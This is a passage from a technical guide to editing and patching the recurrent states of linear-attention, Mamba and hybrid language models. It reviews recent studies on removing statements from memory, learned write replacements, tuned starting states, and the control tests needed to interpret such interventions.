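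$$S' = \alpha S_{\text{old}}, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S' + b\,(v-S'k)\,k^\top .$$

The state currently returns $S'k$ for the key $k$, so the error is $v-S'k$. The write strength $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the layer corrects. The model scales $k$ to length 1, so after the write the state returns $(1-b)S'k + bv$ for $k$.

Take $k=(1,0)$, with a stored value of $(2,1)$ and a new value of $(0,3)$. With $b=1$ and no decay, the error is $(-2,2)$, and the layer adds

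$$\begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The read for $(1,0)$ is now $(0,3)$, as intended, and the read for $(0,1)$ hasn't changed. But a query of $(0.6,0.8)$ has a dot product of 0.6 with the key, so its read shifts by $0.6\times(-2,2)=(-1.2,1.2)$.

### The same correction in weights and in states

ROME's update to a weight matrix has almost the same form as the delta rule. The two formulas are identical if the covariance of the keys is the identity matrix, the key has length 1, and $b=1$. With real keys, the covariance shifts ROME's update away from the key's direction, whereas the delta rule always writes along the key.

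Someone editing a state by hand can also choose the direction. If we replace $k^\top$ in the correction with $w^\top$, for any vector $w$ with $w\cdot k=1$, the read for $k$ still becomes $(0,3)$. With $w=(1,-0.75)$, the read for $(0.6,0.8)$ no longer shifts, because $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$, but the read for $(0,1)$ now shifts by $(1.5,-1.5)$. A state with 128 key dimensions gives more room to protect the queries that matter, but the experimenter has to know which queries those are.

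A state edit also has to survive later tokens. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) points out that a Gated DeltaNet layer rewrites its state at every token, whereas an attention layer never updates a stored key or value. In Gated DeltaNet, a change $D$ to the state becomes $\alpha D(I-bkk^\top)$ at the next token, where $\alpha$, $b$ and $k$ are that token's decay, write strength and key. The change can therefore spread to other keys as well as shrink, while a changed entry in Mamba only shrinks.

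Suppose the next token after our edit has the key $(0.6,0.8)$ with $b=1$ and no decay. The change $(-2,2)(1,0)^\top$ becomes $(-2,2)(0.64,-0.48)^\top$. The read for $(1,0)$ keeps only 64 per cent of the change, and the read for $(0,1)$, which the edit had not changed, shifts by $(0.96,-0.96)$.

Deleting a token's write under the delta rule requires subtracting the whole correction $b(v-S'k)k^\top$, which in the example returns the read for $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$. Subtracting only the new pair $bvk^\top$ leaves that read at $(0,0)$, because the token had already erased the old value. With $b=1$, the old value is no longer in the state, so it has to come from a saved copy.

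Changing the write strength doesn't isolate a single effect either. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) note in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that this one number controls both how much the layer erases and how much it writes. Their model uses separate gates for the two.

### Removing a statement from a conversation

A user might ask an assistant to forget something they said earlier. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, tested whether one can subtract a statement from the memory of Kimi Linear, a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 20 delta-rule layers and 7 attention layers. The goal was to recover the state the model would have built if it had never processed the statement.

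The method runs the model with and without the statement and saves the difference between the two states right after the statement. It carries this difference through the later updates and subtracts the result from the final state. Ramesh proves that this gives the right state only if the later tokens add no new differences, or if those differences cancel out.

The later writes usually don't cancel. Suppose the state right after the statement is 2 in the run with it and 1 in the run without it, and nothing decays. If the next token writes 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, the states end at 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference of 1 from 3 leaves 2 instead of 1. In a real model, later writes differ in every layer except the first because the lower layers have also read the statement.

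In a controlled test that gave both runs the same later inputs, the carried difference was correct to within about six parts per million. In the model's normal operation, it removed little. The table shows how far the recurrent states still were from the correct ones after another 4,096 tokens, as a median share of the correct state's size:

| Correction | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
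| Subtract the saved difference unchanged | 27.5% |
| Subtract it after applying only the decay | 6.0% |
| Subtract it after applying the full updates | 4.4% |
| Return to a saved state and reread the later text | 0% |

Subtracting an outdated difference was worse than doing nothing. The decay alone wasn't enough either, because the delta rule had mixed the key dimensions.

Rereading was also faster, taking 1.3 milliseconds per token compared with 9.4 for carrying the difference. Other implementations might narrow this gap, but they can't make the subtraction exact. A saved copy of all the recurrent states and convolution buffers took 41.4 mebibytes, as much as the log needed to carry a difference through about 88 tokens. But rereading leaves the assistant's later replies unchanged, and they may repeat the deleted statement or depend on it.

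### Replacing a write with a learned one

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) replaced single writes with learned matrices. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of learned patterns, called atoms. These are usually vectors, but WriteSAE's atoms for Gated DeltaNet are outer products, so each has the same form as a write.

Young trained the autoencoders on states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while reading 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Each had 2,048 atoms, of which 316 remained in use in the head that Young studied most closely. The intervention takes place at a token where an atom is active:

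1. Subtract the model's own write, $b\,vk^\top$, from the state.
2. Add the most active atom, scaled by its activation.
3. Continue the run, and measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones (the KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical).

One control run deletes the write, and the other replaces it with a random atom at the same scale. Over 4,851 positions in three layers, the chosen atom changed the predictions less than deletion did in 92.4 per cent of cases. In 89.5 per cent of cases, the chosen atom changed the predictions least and the random atom changed them most.

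| Layer | Chosen atom | Write deleted | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

These are median KL divergences. The atom changes the predictions less than the controls do, but it still changes them a great deal in layers 1 and 17, so it's a poor substitute for the original write. Deletion is also a harsh control, because it removes the new value but leaves the old one erased. A run that skipped the whole update would be a useful addition.

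It's unclear why the atoms work so well. Young sorted them by how closely they align with the writes they replace. The better-aligned group had a typical cosine similarity of only 0.26, and the other group was close to perpendicular. Yet the two groups beat deletion about equally often, in 91.4 and 89.0 per cent of cases. An ordinary autoencoder, with its output reduced to the nearest outer product, did just as well in this model (91.4 per cent against 91.3 for WriteSAE at layer 9). The benefit may come from restoring a dominant direction of the state rather than reproducing the particular write.

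The method also works in some models and not in others:

| Model | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% |

Chance is 50 per cent. According to the paper's discussion, learned atoms still beat deletion in RWKV-7, but the paper's figure contradicts this. The failure in Qwen3.5-4B is the most worrying, because that model has the same architecture as the smaller one and its autoencoder rebuilt the states more accurately. Evidently, an autoencoder can learn to rebuild states without learning atoms that can stand in for a write.

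### Does writing to the state put a word in the output?

Young also derived a formula for how an added outer product $vw^\top$ changes the logit of a given token. It multiplies the share of the addition that survives the decay, the overlap between $w$ and the later query, and the overlap between $v$ and the token's output vector. The formula leaves out the delta rule's erasures, which is reasonable when later keys barely overlap with $w$.

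The paper reports that the formula explains 98 per cent of the variance in measured changes. The main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting a scale factor to the measurements. In a separate test with 2,000 single writes, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84.6 per cent of cases but barely predicted its size (correlation 0.16). It also failed to predict the changes in Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B.

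Young raised the share of continuations containing a target word from 33.3 to 100 per cent by writing to the state. Young used the formula to choose a direction for each target and wrote it at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. The directions didn't come from learned atoms, so the result isn't evidence that the atoms can steer a model.

The figure also covers only one of four groups of targets, the group of tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. In the other three groups, the target never appeared, with or without the edit.

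| Targets | Trials | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 100–1,000 | 300 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Other three groups | 900 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,200 | 8.3% | 25.0% |

A trial counted as a success if the token appeared anywhere in the next 20, whether or not the text still made sense. The trials reused 30 prompts at five positions each, so they are far from independent. Young reports no comparison with an edit of the same size in a random direction. Doubling the size of the edit lowered the overall success rate from 25.0 to 16.7 per cent, and the same kind of edit had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. The result shows that writing to one head's state can bring a moderately unlikely word into the output, but not that the method works for words in general.

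A test on Qwen3.5-4B did use learned atoms and had a better control. Strengthening atoms that are active at the ends of sentences cut the number of line breaks in 400 generated tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. In the control, strengthening random atoms at twice the dose raised the number to 19.0.

### Learning the state a model starts from

One can also replace the zeros in a model's starting state with learned numbers and leave the weights unchanged. This amounts to patching the state before the first token, with values that come from training instead of a donor run.

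*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) used gradient descent to adjust the starting states of all 24 recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-4B, 12.6 million numbers in total. The training data were about 48 programming solutions that the model had written itself and that passed their tests. On 84 new programming problems, the share solved rose from 48.8 to 72.2 per cent. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 61.5 per cent. In Falcon-H1-7B, state tuning and LoRA were about equal, at 71.8 and 71.4 per cent, up from 40.5.

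The effect of the starting state fades, like that of any other patch. By the last token of the prompt, its measured effect on the model's predictions had fallen to 0.03 per cent. Yet of the 27 problems that one tuned model newly solved, 23 had an answer that differed from the old one at the first character, which depends on the prediction at the last prompt token, where the measured effect was smallest. These results can both be true if the model gave the old and new first characters nearly equal probability, so that a small change was enough to switch between them.

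This suggests that the learned state mostly draws out skills that the model already has. The largest gain, Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 32.1 to 76.1 per cent, fits that explanation because Young had lowered the model's starting score by switching off its step-by-step reasoning. The gains also carried over only weakly to other tasks, with improvements of 4.8 and 2.8 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems and none on writing database queries. Even random starting numbers improved recall in Airlangga and colleagues' experiment, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a starting state contains information about the task.

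The idea of correcting a recurrent state is older than any of these models. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the states of an LSTM, an earlier kind of recurrent network. They trained classifiers to predict from its internal states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When a classifier was wrong, they adjusted the state until the classifier's prediction was right, and the network then predicted the correct verb form much more often. They used the classifier to work out which way to move the state, so they needed no donor prompt.

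### When attention can look up the original text

All these edits are harder to interpret in hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrence either in separate layers, as in Qwen3.5, or side by side in every layer, as in Falcon-H1. If an edit removes a name from the recurrent state, the model can still retrieve it from the prompt through attention.

Ramesh's experiments on Kimi Linear show how well this works. In one example, he set all the recurrent matrices to zero, and the model still ranked the code it was supposed to have lost first, with a probability of 0.88. Subtracting a statement from the recurrent state alone never stopped the model from repeating it. He then compared several treatments on 40 made-up administrative records:

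| Treatment | Model repeats the deleted value | Extra log probability of the value (nats per token) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| Tell the model to forget it | 33 of 40 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Hide the statement from attention | 0 of 40 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hide it and correct the recurrent state | 0 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Return to a saved state and reread | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0.50 |

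The detection score measures how well someone who already suspects the value can tell, from the model's probabilities, whether it was once in the prompt. Random guessing scores 0.50. Hiding the statement from attention stopped the model from repeating it but left a detectable trace. Correcting the recurrent state as well removed about 96 per cent of the remaining extra log probability, so most of that trace must have passed through the recurrent layers.

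In the earlier test, the same kind of correction barely moved the states closer to the correct ones. So most of the difference between two states may have little to do with the fact in question, and the distance between states is a poor guide to what information a model can still output.

One might suspect that a hybrid ignores its recurrent layers altogether. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested this by switching off each kind of layer in two small hybrids. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both models fell to about the level of guessing whichever kind was missing. The effects on perplexity differed more:

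| Model | Intact | Without recurrent layers | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

The Qwen comparison is uneven because it removes 18 layers in one case and 6 in the other, along with their feed-forward parts. Removing 18 layers at random did even more damage. The Falcon comparison is fairer because Borobia and colleagues could switch off either part of a layer and leave the rest running. Both models need their recurrent layers. But switching off a layer also stops it from processing the current token, so the result doesn't show that the layer stores facts from the prompt.

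In some hybrids made by converting a trained transformer, the recurrent part contributes little. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) examined models that combine ordinary attention over nearby tokens with a recurrent form of attention. One model averaged 71.1 per cent on six benchmarks with both parts running, but 34.0 per cent with only the recurrent part. Nearly all of its performance came from the ordinary attention. A state edit that has no effect in such a model may have changed a part that the model hardly uses.

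Reasoning before answering can also undo an edit. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) copied a model's internal record of where several objects were from one story to another. When the model answered directly, its answers about the moved objects matched the copied record in 28 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 13 to 39 per cent after a sham edit. When it reasoned first, it worked out the locations again from the story and overrode the edit. A hybrid model could recover in the same way after an edit to its recurrent state, because its attention layers can still read the original statement, so the edit should also cover that statement's stored keys and values.

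## Checking that an intervention shows what it seems to show

If a change to the recurrent state has no effect, the model may not need that state, or the program may have discarded the change before the next token. A large effect can also mislead, because a patched state can disrupt the computation without conveying any information. It makes sense to check the code first, since a bug there invalidates every later result.

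### Patching a run with itself, and resuming it

The first test is to save the state at some token and paste it back into the same run at the same token. The predictions should not change. If they do, the code may be pasting the state one token late or into the wrong layer, storing it at lower precision, or leaving out the convolution buffer. The test takes only one extra run per site, so one can repeat it for every layer and every kind of activation.

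Self-patching cannot reveal a patch that never reaches the model, because such a patch also changes nothing. The second test therefore runs the model on the same prompt twice, once without stopping and once with a pause after token $t$ to save the cache and load it again. The logits after token $t$ should be the same in both runs.

The 2026 code change *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* in Hugging Face's Transformers library corrected a fault that this test would have caught. (GDN stands for Gated DeltaNet.) Qwen3.5's recurrent layers silently ignored their cached state unless the next input was a single token, the same fault that can spoil a whole-state swap. Anyone who patched the state and then fed in the question as a block would have measured an effect of exactly zero in every layer, even though the self-patching test would have passed.

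The clearest symptom of a failed patch is an effect of exactly zero, because real patches to unimportant sites nearly always move the logits a little. The generated text is a less reliable sign. Qwen3.5's attention layers have their own cache, and the faulty predictions drifted towards words that were frequent in the context, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of the edit.

Qwen3-Next had the same fault. OLMo's hybrid model had it only in the short convolution, so a patch to its recurrent state would have worked, but the next few writes to that state would have been wrong. The developers added a test that is easy to copy. It feeds in the next token alone, then again from the same cache as the first token of a block. The prediction at that token cannot depend on later tokens, so the two results should match. Before the fix, they differed in every element.

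A test of whether two runs agree has to allow for rounding. When Wang and Reid replayed some of their Mamba-3 runs, the logits differed by 0.20 to 0.22 depending on the context in which the GPU routines ran. This difference changed a top prediction, and in one of 728 trials it moved the target word from fifth place to sixth, which turned a success into a failure. Repeating an unpatched run under the conditions of the experiment measures this noise, and a patch effect smaller than that can't be distinguished from it.

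### Donors that should not work

In this example, the prompt about Pelé is the recipient and the one about Michael Jordan is the donor. If pasting in the donor's state changes "soccer" to "basketball", three more patches help explain why.

| What to paste in | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| The state from a prompt about Messi, who also played soccer | "Soccer" stays on top | Any foreign state damages the answer |
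| The state from an unrelated sentence of the same length | "Basketball" does not rise | The score rewards damage, or the word rises after any disturbance |
| The recipient's own state plus a random change as large as the one Jordan's state makes | Little or no effect | The site is fragile, and the content of the patch may not matter |

Random changes do sometimes succeed. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a test on about 65,000 patches that had already worked in the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 mathematics problems. The experimenters rotated each pasted vector $v$ away from its original direction without changing its length:

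$$\tilde v = \|v\|\left(\alpha\,\hat v+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat u\right).$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction of $v$, $\hat u$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one. The success rate fell steadily as $\alpha$ decreased, but 20.7 per cent of the patches still worked at $\alpha=0$, where the new vector kept only the length of the old one. About a fifth of the apparent effect therefore did not depend on the vector's content.

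Wang and Reid's edits to recurrent states did much better against this kind of control. Each edit shifted the state from one word towards another, for example from Canada towards Brazil after a request to name a country. A trial counted as a success if the new word became one of the five most likely next tokens.

| Model | State edited towards the new word | Random changes of equal size, three runs |
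|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion parameters | 290 of 446 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 258 of 335 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5 billion | 662 of 728 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | 489 of 621 | 17, 11, 3 |

However, an edit can easily beat a random direction, because in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to anything the model uses. Reversing the edit is a harder test, because the reversed edit acts along the same line. In Mamba-2, the reversed edit never succeeded, and it made the new word's rank worse in all 335 trials.

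In another experiment, they deleted up to ten directions that their method linked to words at each token of Mamba-2's residual stream, and only 22 of 37 correct answers stayed correct. Deleting ten ordinary coordinates with matched variance also left 22, so the drop doesn't show that the model needs the word-linked directions in particular.

The comparison should also include the unedited model. On questions that needed a further step of reasoning, Mamba-1 gave the requested answer in 1 of 90 trials, whether or not its state was edited. Mamba-3 gave it in 16 trials with the same edit and in 1 without it.

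### A state that no text produces

A patch can pass these controls and still put the model into a state that it never reaches by reading text. Suppose a layer's state has two entries, and every possible text leaves the pair within a distance of 1 from the origin. One text gives $(1,0)$ and another gives $(0,1)$. Copying the first entry of the first state into the second gives $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 from the origin, so no text produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates can do this for any region of normal states except a box with its sides along the axes.

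In a purely recurrent model, swapping all the states and buffers doesn't create an unnatural state, because the result is the donor's memory. Swapping one layer's whole state gives that layer a state it really produced, but the other layers' states come from a different text. Swapping only some heads or entries also mixes states from the two texts within the layer. So the more precisely a patch localizes something, the more likely it is to create an unnatural state.

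This often does no harm, since later computation may not use the unusual part. In a recurrent layer, though, it is harmless only if no later token uses that part. Each token reads the state along its own direction $C_t$, so a change that has no effect at one token may have one five tokens later.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how the harmful kind can go unnoticed. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Real inputs of class A give a sum of 0.25 or 0.5, always through the first two units. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs of class B gives sums of 0.5 and 0.25, so the intervention appears to work perfectly. But the 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit, which no real input activates, so part of the experiment tested a pathway that the network never uses.

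One can measure how unusual a patched activation $a$ is. The library *reward-lens* collects activations from normal runs, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

which measures distance in units of the normal variation. By default it flags a patch if $D$ exceeds 2. That threshold suits a single number, but it would be far too strict for a recurrent state. For the 16 entries of one Mamba channel, a perfectly ordinary state typically has a distance of about 4, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A better threshold comes from the distances of normal states that did not go into the mean and covariance.

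A high distance alone does not invalidate the conclusion drawn from a patch, as Grant and colleagues point out. They found shifted activations with several standard methods, and they recommend reporting the shift and trying the same intervention in different contexts.

### When every state looks the same

Even the size of a change is hard to judge in raw coordinates. In *Lost in State Space* (May 2026), Wagh and Singh compared the final recurrent states of Mamba-130M after unrelated sentences. They averaged the 16 entries of each channel, then computed the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The mean similarity was 0.9999. The first three numbers were −0.0024, 0.0045 and −0.0032 for "The cat sat on the mat", and −0.0024, 0.0045 and −0.0033 for a sentence about quantum entanglement.

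The states probably do contain information about the sentences, even though a small classifier that Wagh and Singh trained on these vectors to recognize acceptable English put all 1,043 test sentences into the larger class. Another classifier used vectors of the same kind to tell positive from negative reviews with 79.0 per cent accuracy, which would be impossible if the vectors were constant. Hossain and colleagues also reconstructed short texts almost perfectly from the states and buffers of a Mamba model of this size. The most likely explanation is that all the states share one large component and the information is in small differences around it.

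The exact figure is less certain. The study covers one small model, and averaging over the 16 entries discards any differences among them. Wagh and Singh report a mean similarity of 0.9992 for the same kind of state on a benchmark of sentence pairs. They suggest that slow decay and shared write directions cause the similarity, but they did not test this.

If other models behave in the same way, raw cosine similarity barely indicates whether two states hold the same content. For example, the states $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$, where only the second number depends on the text, have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Subtracting their mean, $(100, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose cosine similarity is −1. One should therefore subtract the average state over many prompts before comparing directions. An error stated as a percentage of the state's size can mislead in the same way, because even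 a small percentage can be larger than the whole difference between the states for two texts.

Replacing a state with a random vector is a misleading control when the donor's and recipient's states are nearly identical. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$ differ by $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length. If the similarity is 0.9999, patching in the donor's state changes the recipient's state by 1.4 per cent of its length. A random vector of the same length changes it by about 141 per cent, a hundred times as much. This would probably disrupt the prediction and make the real patch look precise by comparison. The control should instead add to the recipient's state a random vector as long as the difference between the two states.

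A random vector of equal length is still only a rough match for a real difference between states. In the middle of Mamba-2's residual stream, Wang and Reid found one coordinate that is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate. Removing it reduced the squared length by 85 per cent on average and left none of 37 previously correct answers correct. A random vector spreads its length over all coordinates, so it changes such a coordinate much less than a real difference might. The difference between the states of two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length, is a more realistic control.

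### Patching a learned subspace

Replacing a whole state shows that it contains something relevant, but not how the model stores it. A variable such as the sport may be spread over many entries, each of which also helps to store other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search for this case. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe it, the method has three steps:

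1. Rotate the donor's and the recipient's activations with the same matrix $R$.
2. Replace a few of the recipient's rotated coordinates with the donor's.
3. Rotate the result back, and let the model continue.

With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the patched outputs match those of a simple algorithm that the model might be using. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

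Their example is a network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds these, and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. For $(0,1)$ the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and for $(1,1)$ they are 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose we try to change the first input of $(0,1)$ to 1 by copying the first hidden number from the $(1,1)$ run. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false", because $x_1$ is stored across both hidden numbers and we copied only one. If we first rotate the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals $x_1$. Copying that coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true".

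A full rotation is impractical for a large recurrent state. One layer of Mamba-2.8b has 81,920 state entries, so the rotation matrix $R$ would have 6.7 billion entries, more than twice the model's parameter count. One can instead learn only the few directions to be exchanged, or work on a single head.

### When the model stores order by size

The method assumes that each variable has its own directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a recurrent network that works differently. They trained GRUs, an older kind of gated recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Networks of every size learned the task. The team then tried to change single symbols in the final state, in three ways:

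| Share of interventions that worked | 48 state entries | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch a subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change a symbol at the scale of its position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The small networks store the sequence roughly as a decimal number stores its digits. 0.372 holds 3, 7 and 2 on a single axis, and each digit's place determines how much it adds to the total. Patching that axis replaces all three digits at once, so no linear patch can change only the 7. Turning the 7 into a 5 requires subtracting 0.02, which means knowing the scale of the second place.

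The successful intervention does the same with vectors. It learns a vector $E$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$:

$$h' = h + s_j\odot(E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j=g\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b .$$

The numbers $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned separately for each state entry. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, the intervention worked only 21 per cent of the time in the network with 64 entries. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it as the next input, and removes it from the state, so that the next symbol then has the largest scale. Classifiers, including a non-linear one, failed to predict the whole sequence at once.

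The team also checked that the linear method was not to blame for the failure. The method did work on equally small networks that did not take their own outputs back in as inputs. But changing symbols by scale also worked in the large networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so an intervention can succeed without matching how the network organizes its memory.

Nobody knows whether Mamba stores anything this way. Its decay factors shrink earlier writes relative to later ones, which could produce a similar code. Csordás and colleagues think such codes could arise in models of Mamba's kind but tested only GRUs. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly. Even so, a failed linear patch is weak evidence that a recurrent state lacks a piece of information.

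### Maps that fit anything

Allowing any invertible function in place of the rotation, however complicated, would make the test uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that some such function will align the network with practically any algorithm for the task, provided that the network solves the task, its activations lose no information about the input, and every output is reachable. The input can be recovered from the activation, so the function can be constructed to make each intervention produce an activation that gives the output the algorithm requires.

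In their experiments, ordinary training found such functions. On indirect object identification, a complex enough map scored close to 100 per cent even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored well only after the model had begun to learn the task.

The theorem's assumption that no information is lost is more doubtful for a recurrent state than for a transformer. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption almost certainly holds for transformers before training if one ignores rounding. In a recurrent layer, an old write can decay until rounding removes it. With short prompts, though, the state probably keeps enough information for the objection to apply.

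The proof does not cover unseen data, so one practical check is to test the map on such data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. Another check is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, where a high score must come from the map. The GRU intervention is more convincing than an unrestricted map because it makes a specific assumption about how scale depends on position.

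*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a model has one coordinate for the gender of a sentence's subject, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", which nothing later in the model uses. A second coordinate, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, decides between "is" and "are". "The man" gives $(-3,-1)$ and "the woman" gives $(3,-1)$. If we patch from "the woman" into "the man" along the diagonal between the two axes, matching the donor's value adds $(3,3)$ to the recipient, which gives $(0,2)$. The model switches to "are", as if the subject's gender controlled the verb's number, although both subjects were singular.

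Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false variables in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Recurrent states may be especially prone to them, because a state can hold a lot of information that is not used at any later token. One check is to fit the same map to a rule that the model clearly does not follow, such as gender determining the verb's number. If that fit also succeeds, a high score for the rule of interest is only weak evidence that the model follows it.

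### The least evidence for each conclusion

All the conclusions in this table assume that the self-patching and resumption tests have passed.

| Conclusion | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| This layer's state can change the answer in the expected way | A matched donor changes the answer, while a same-answer donor, an unrelated donor and a random change of equal size do not |
| The information entered this state at a particular token | The effect of state patches begins at that token, and patching the convolution output there has the same effect |
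| The model relies on this state when it reads normally | Corrupting the state in a clean run harms the answer in several contexts, and the patched state lies within the normal range |
| The answer does not depend on this layer's state | Corrupting the whole state at several tokens has no effect, alone or together with other layers, and a patch known to work does have one |
| The last token gets the information directly from an earlier token | Blocking the earlier token's input lowers the answer's probability while the reads at all tokens before the last keep their normal values |
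| The state stores a variable in a linear subspace | A learned subspace patch works on unseen names, but fails on a model with random weights and for a rule the model does not follow |
| A hybrid model does not need its recurrent state for this answer | Corrupting the state has no effect even when attention cannot reach the original statement |
| An edit changed a fact and not just a phrase | The new answer appears in paraphrases, reversed statements and questions that need a further step, while answers about similar subjects stay the same |
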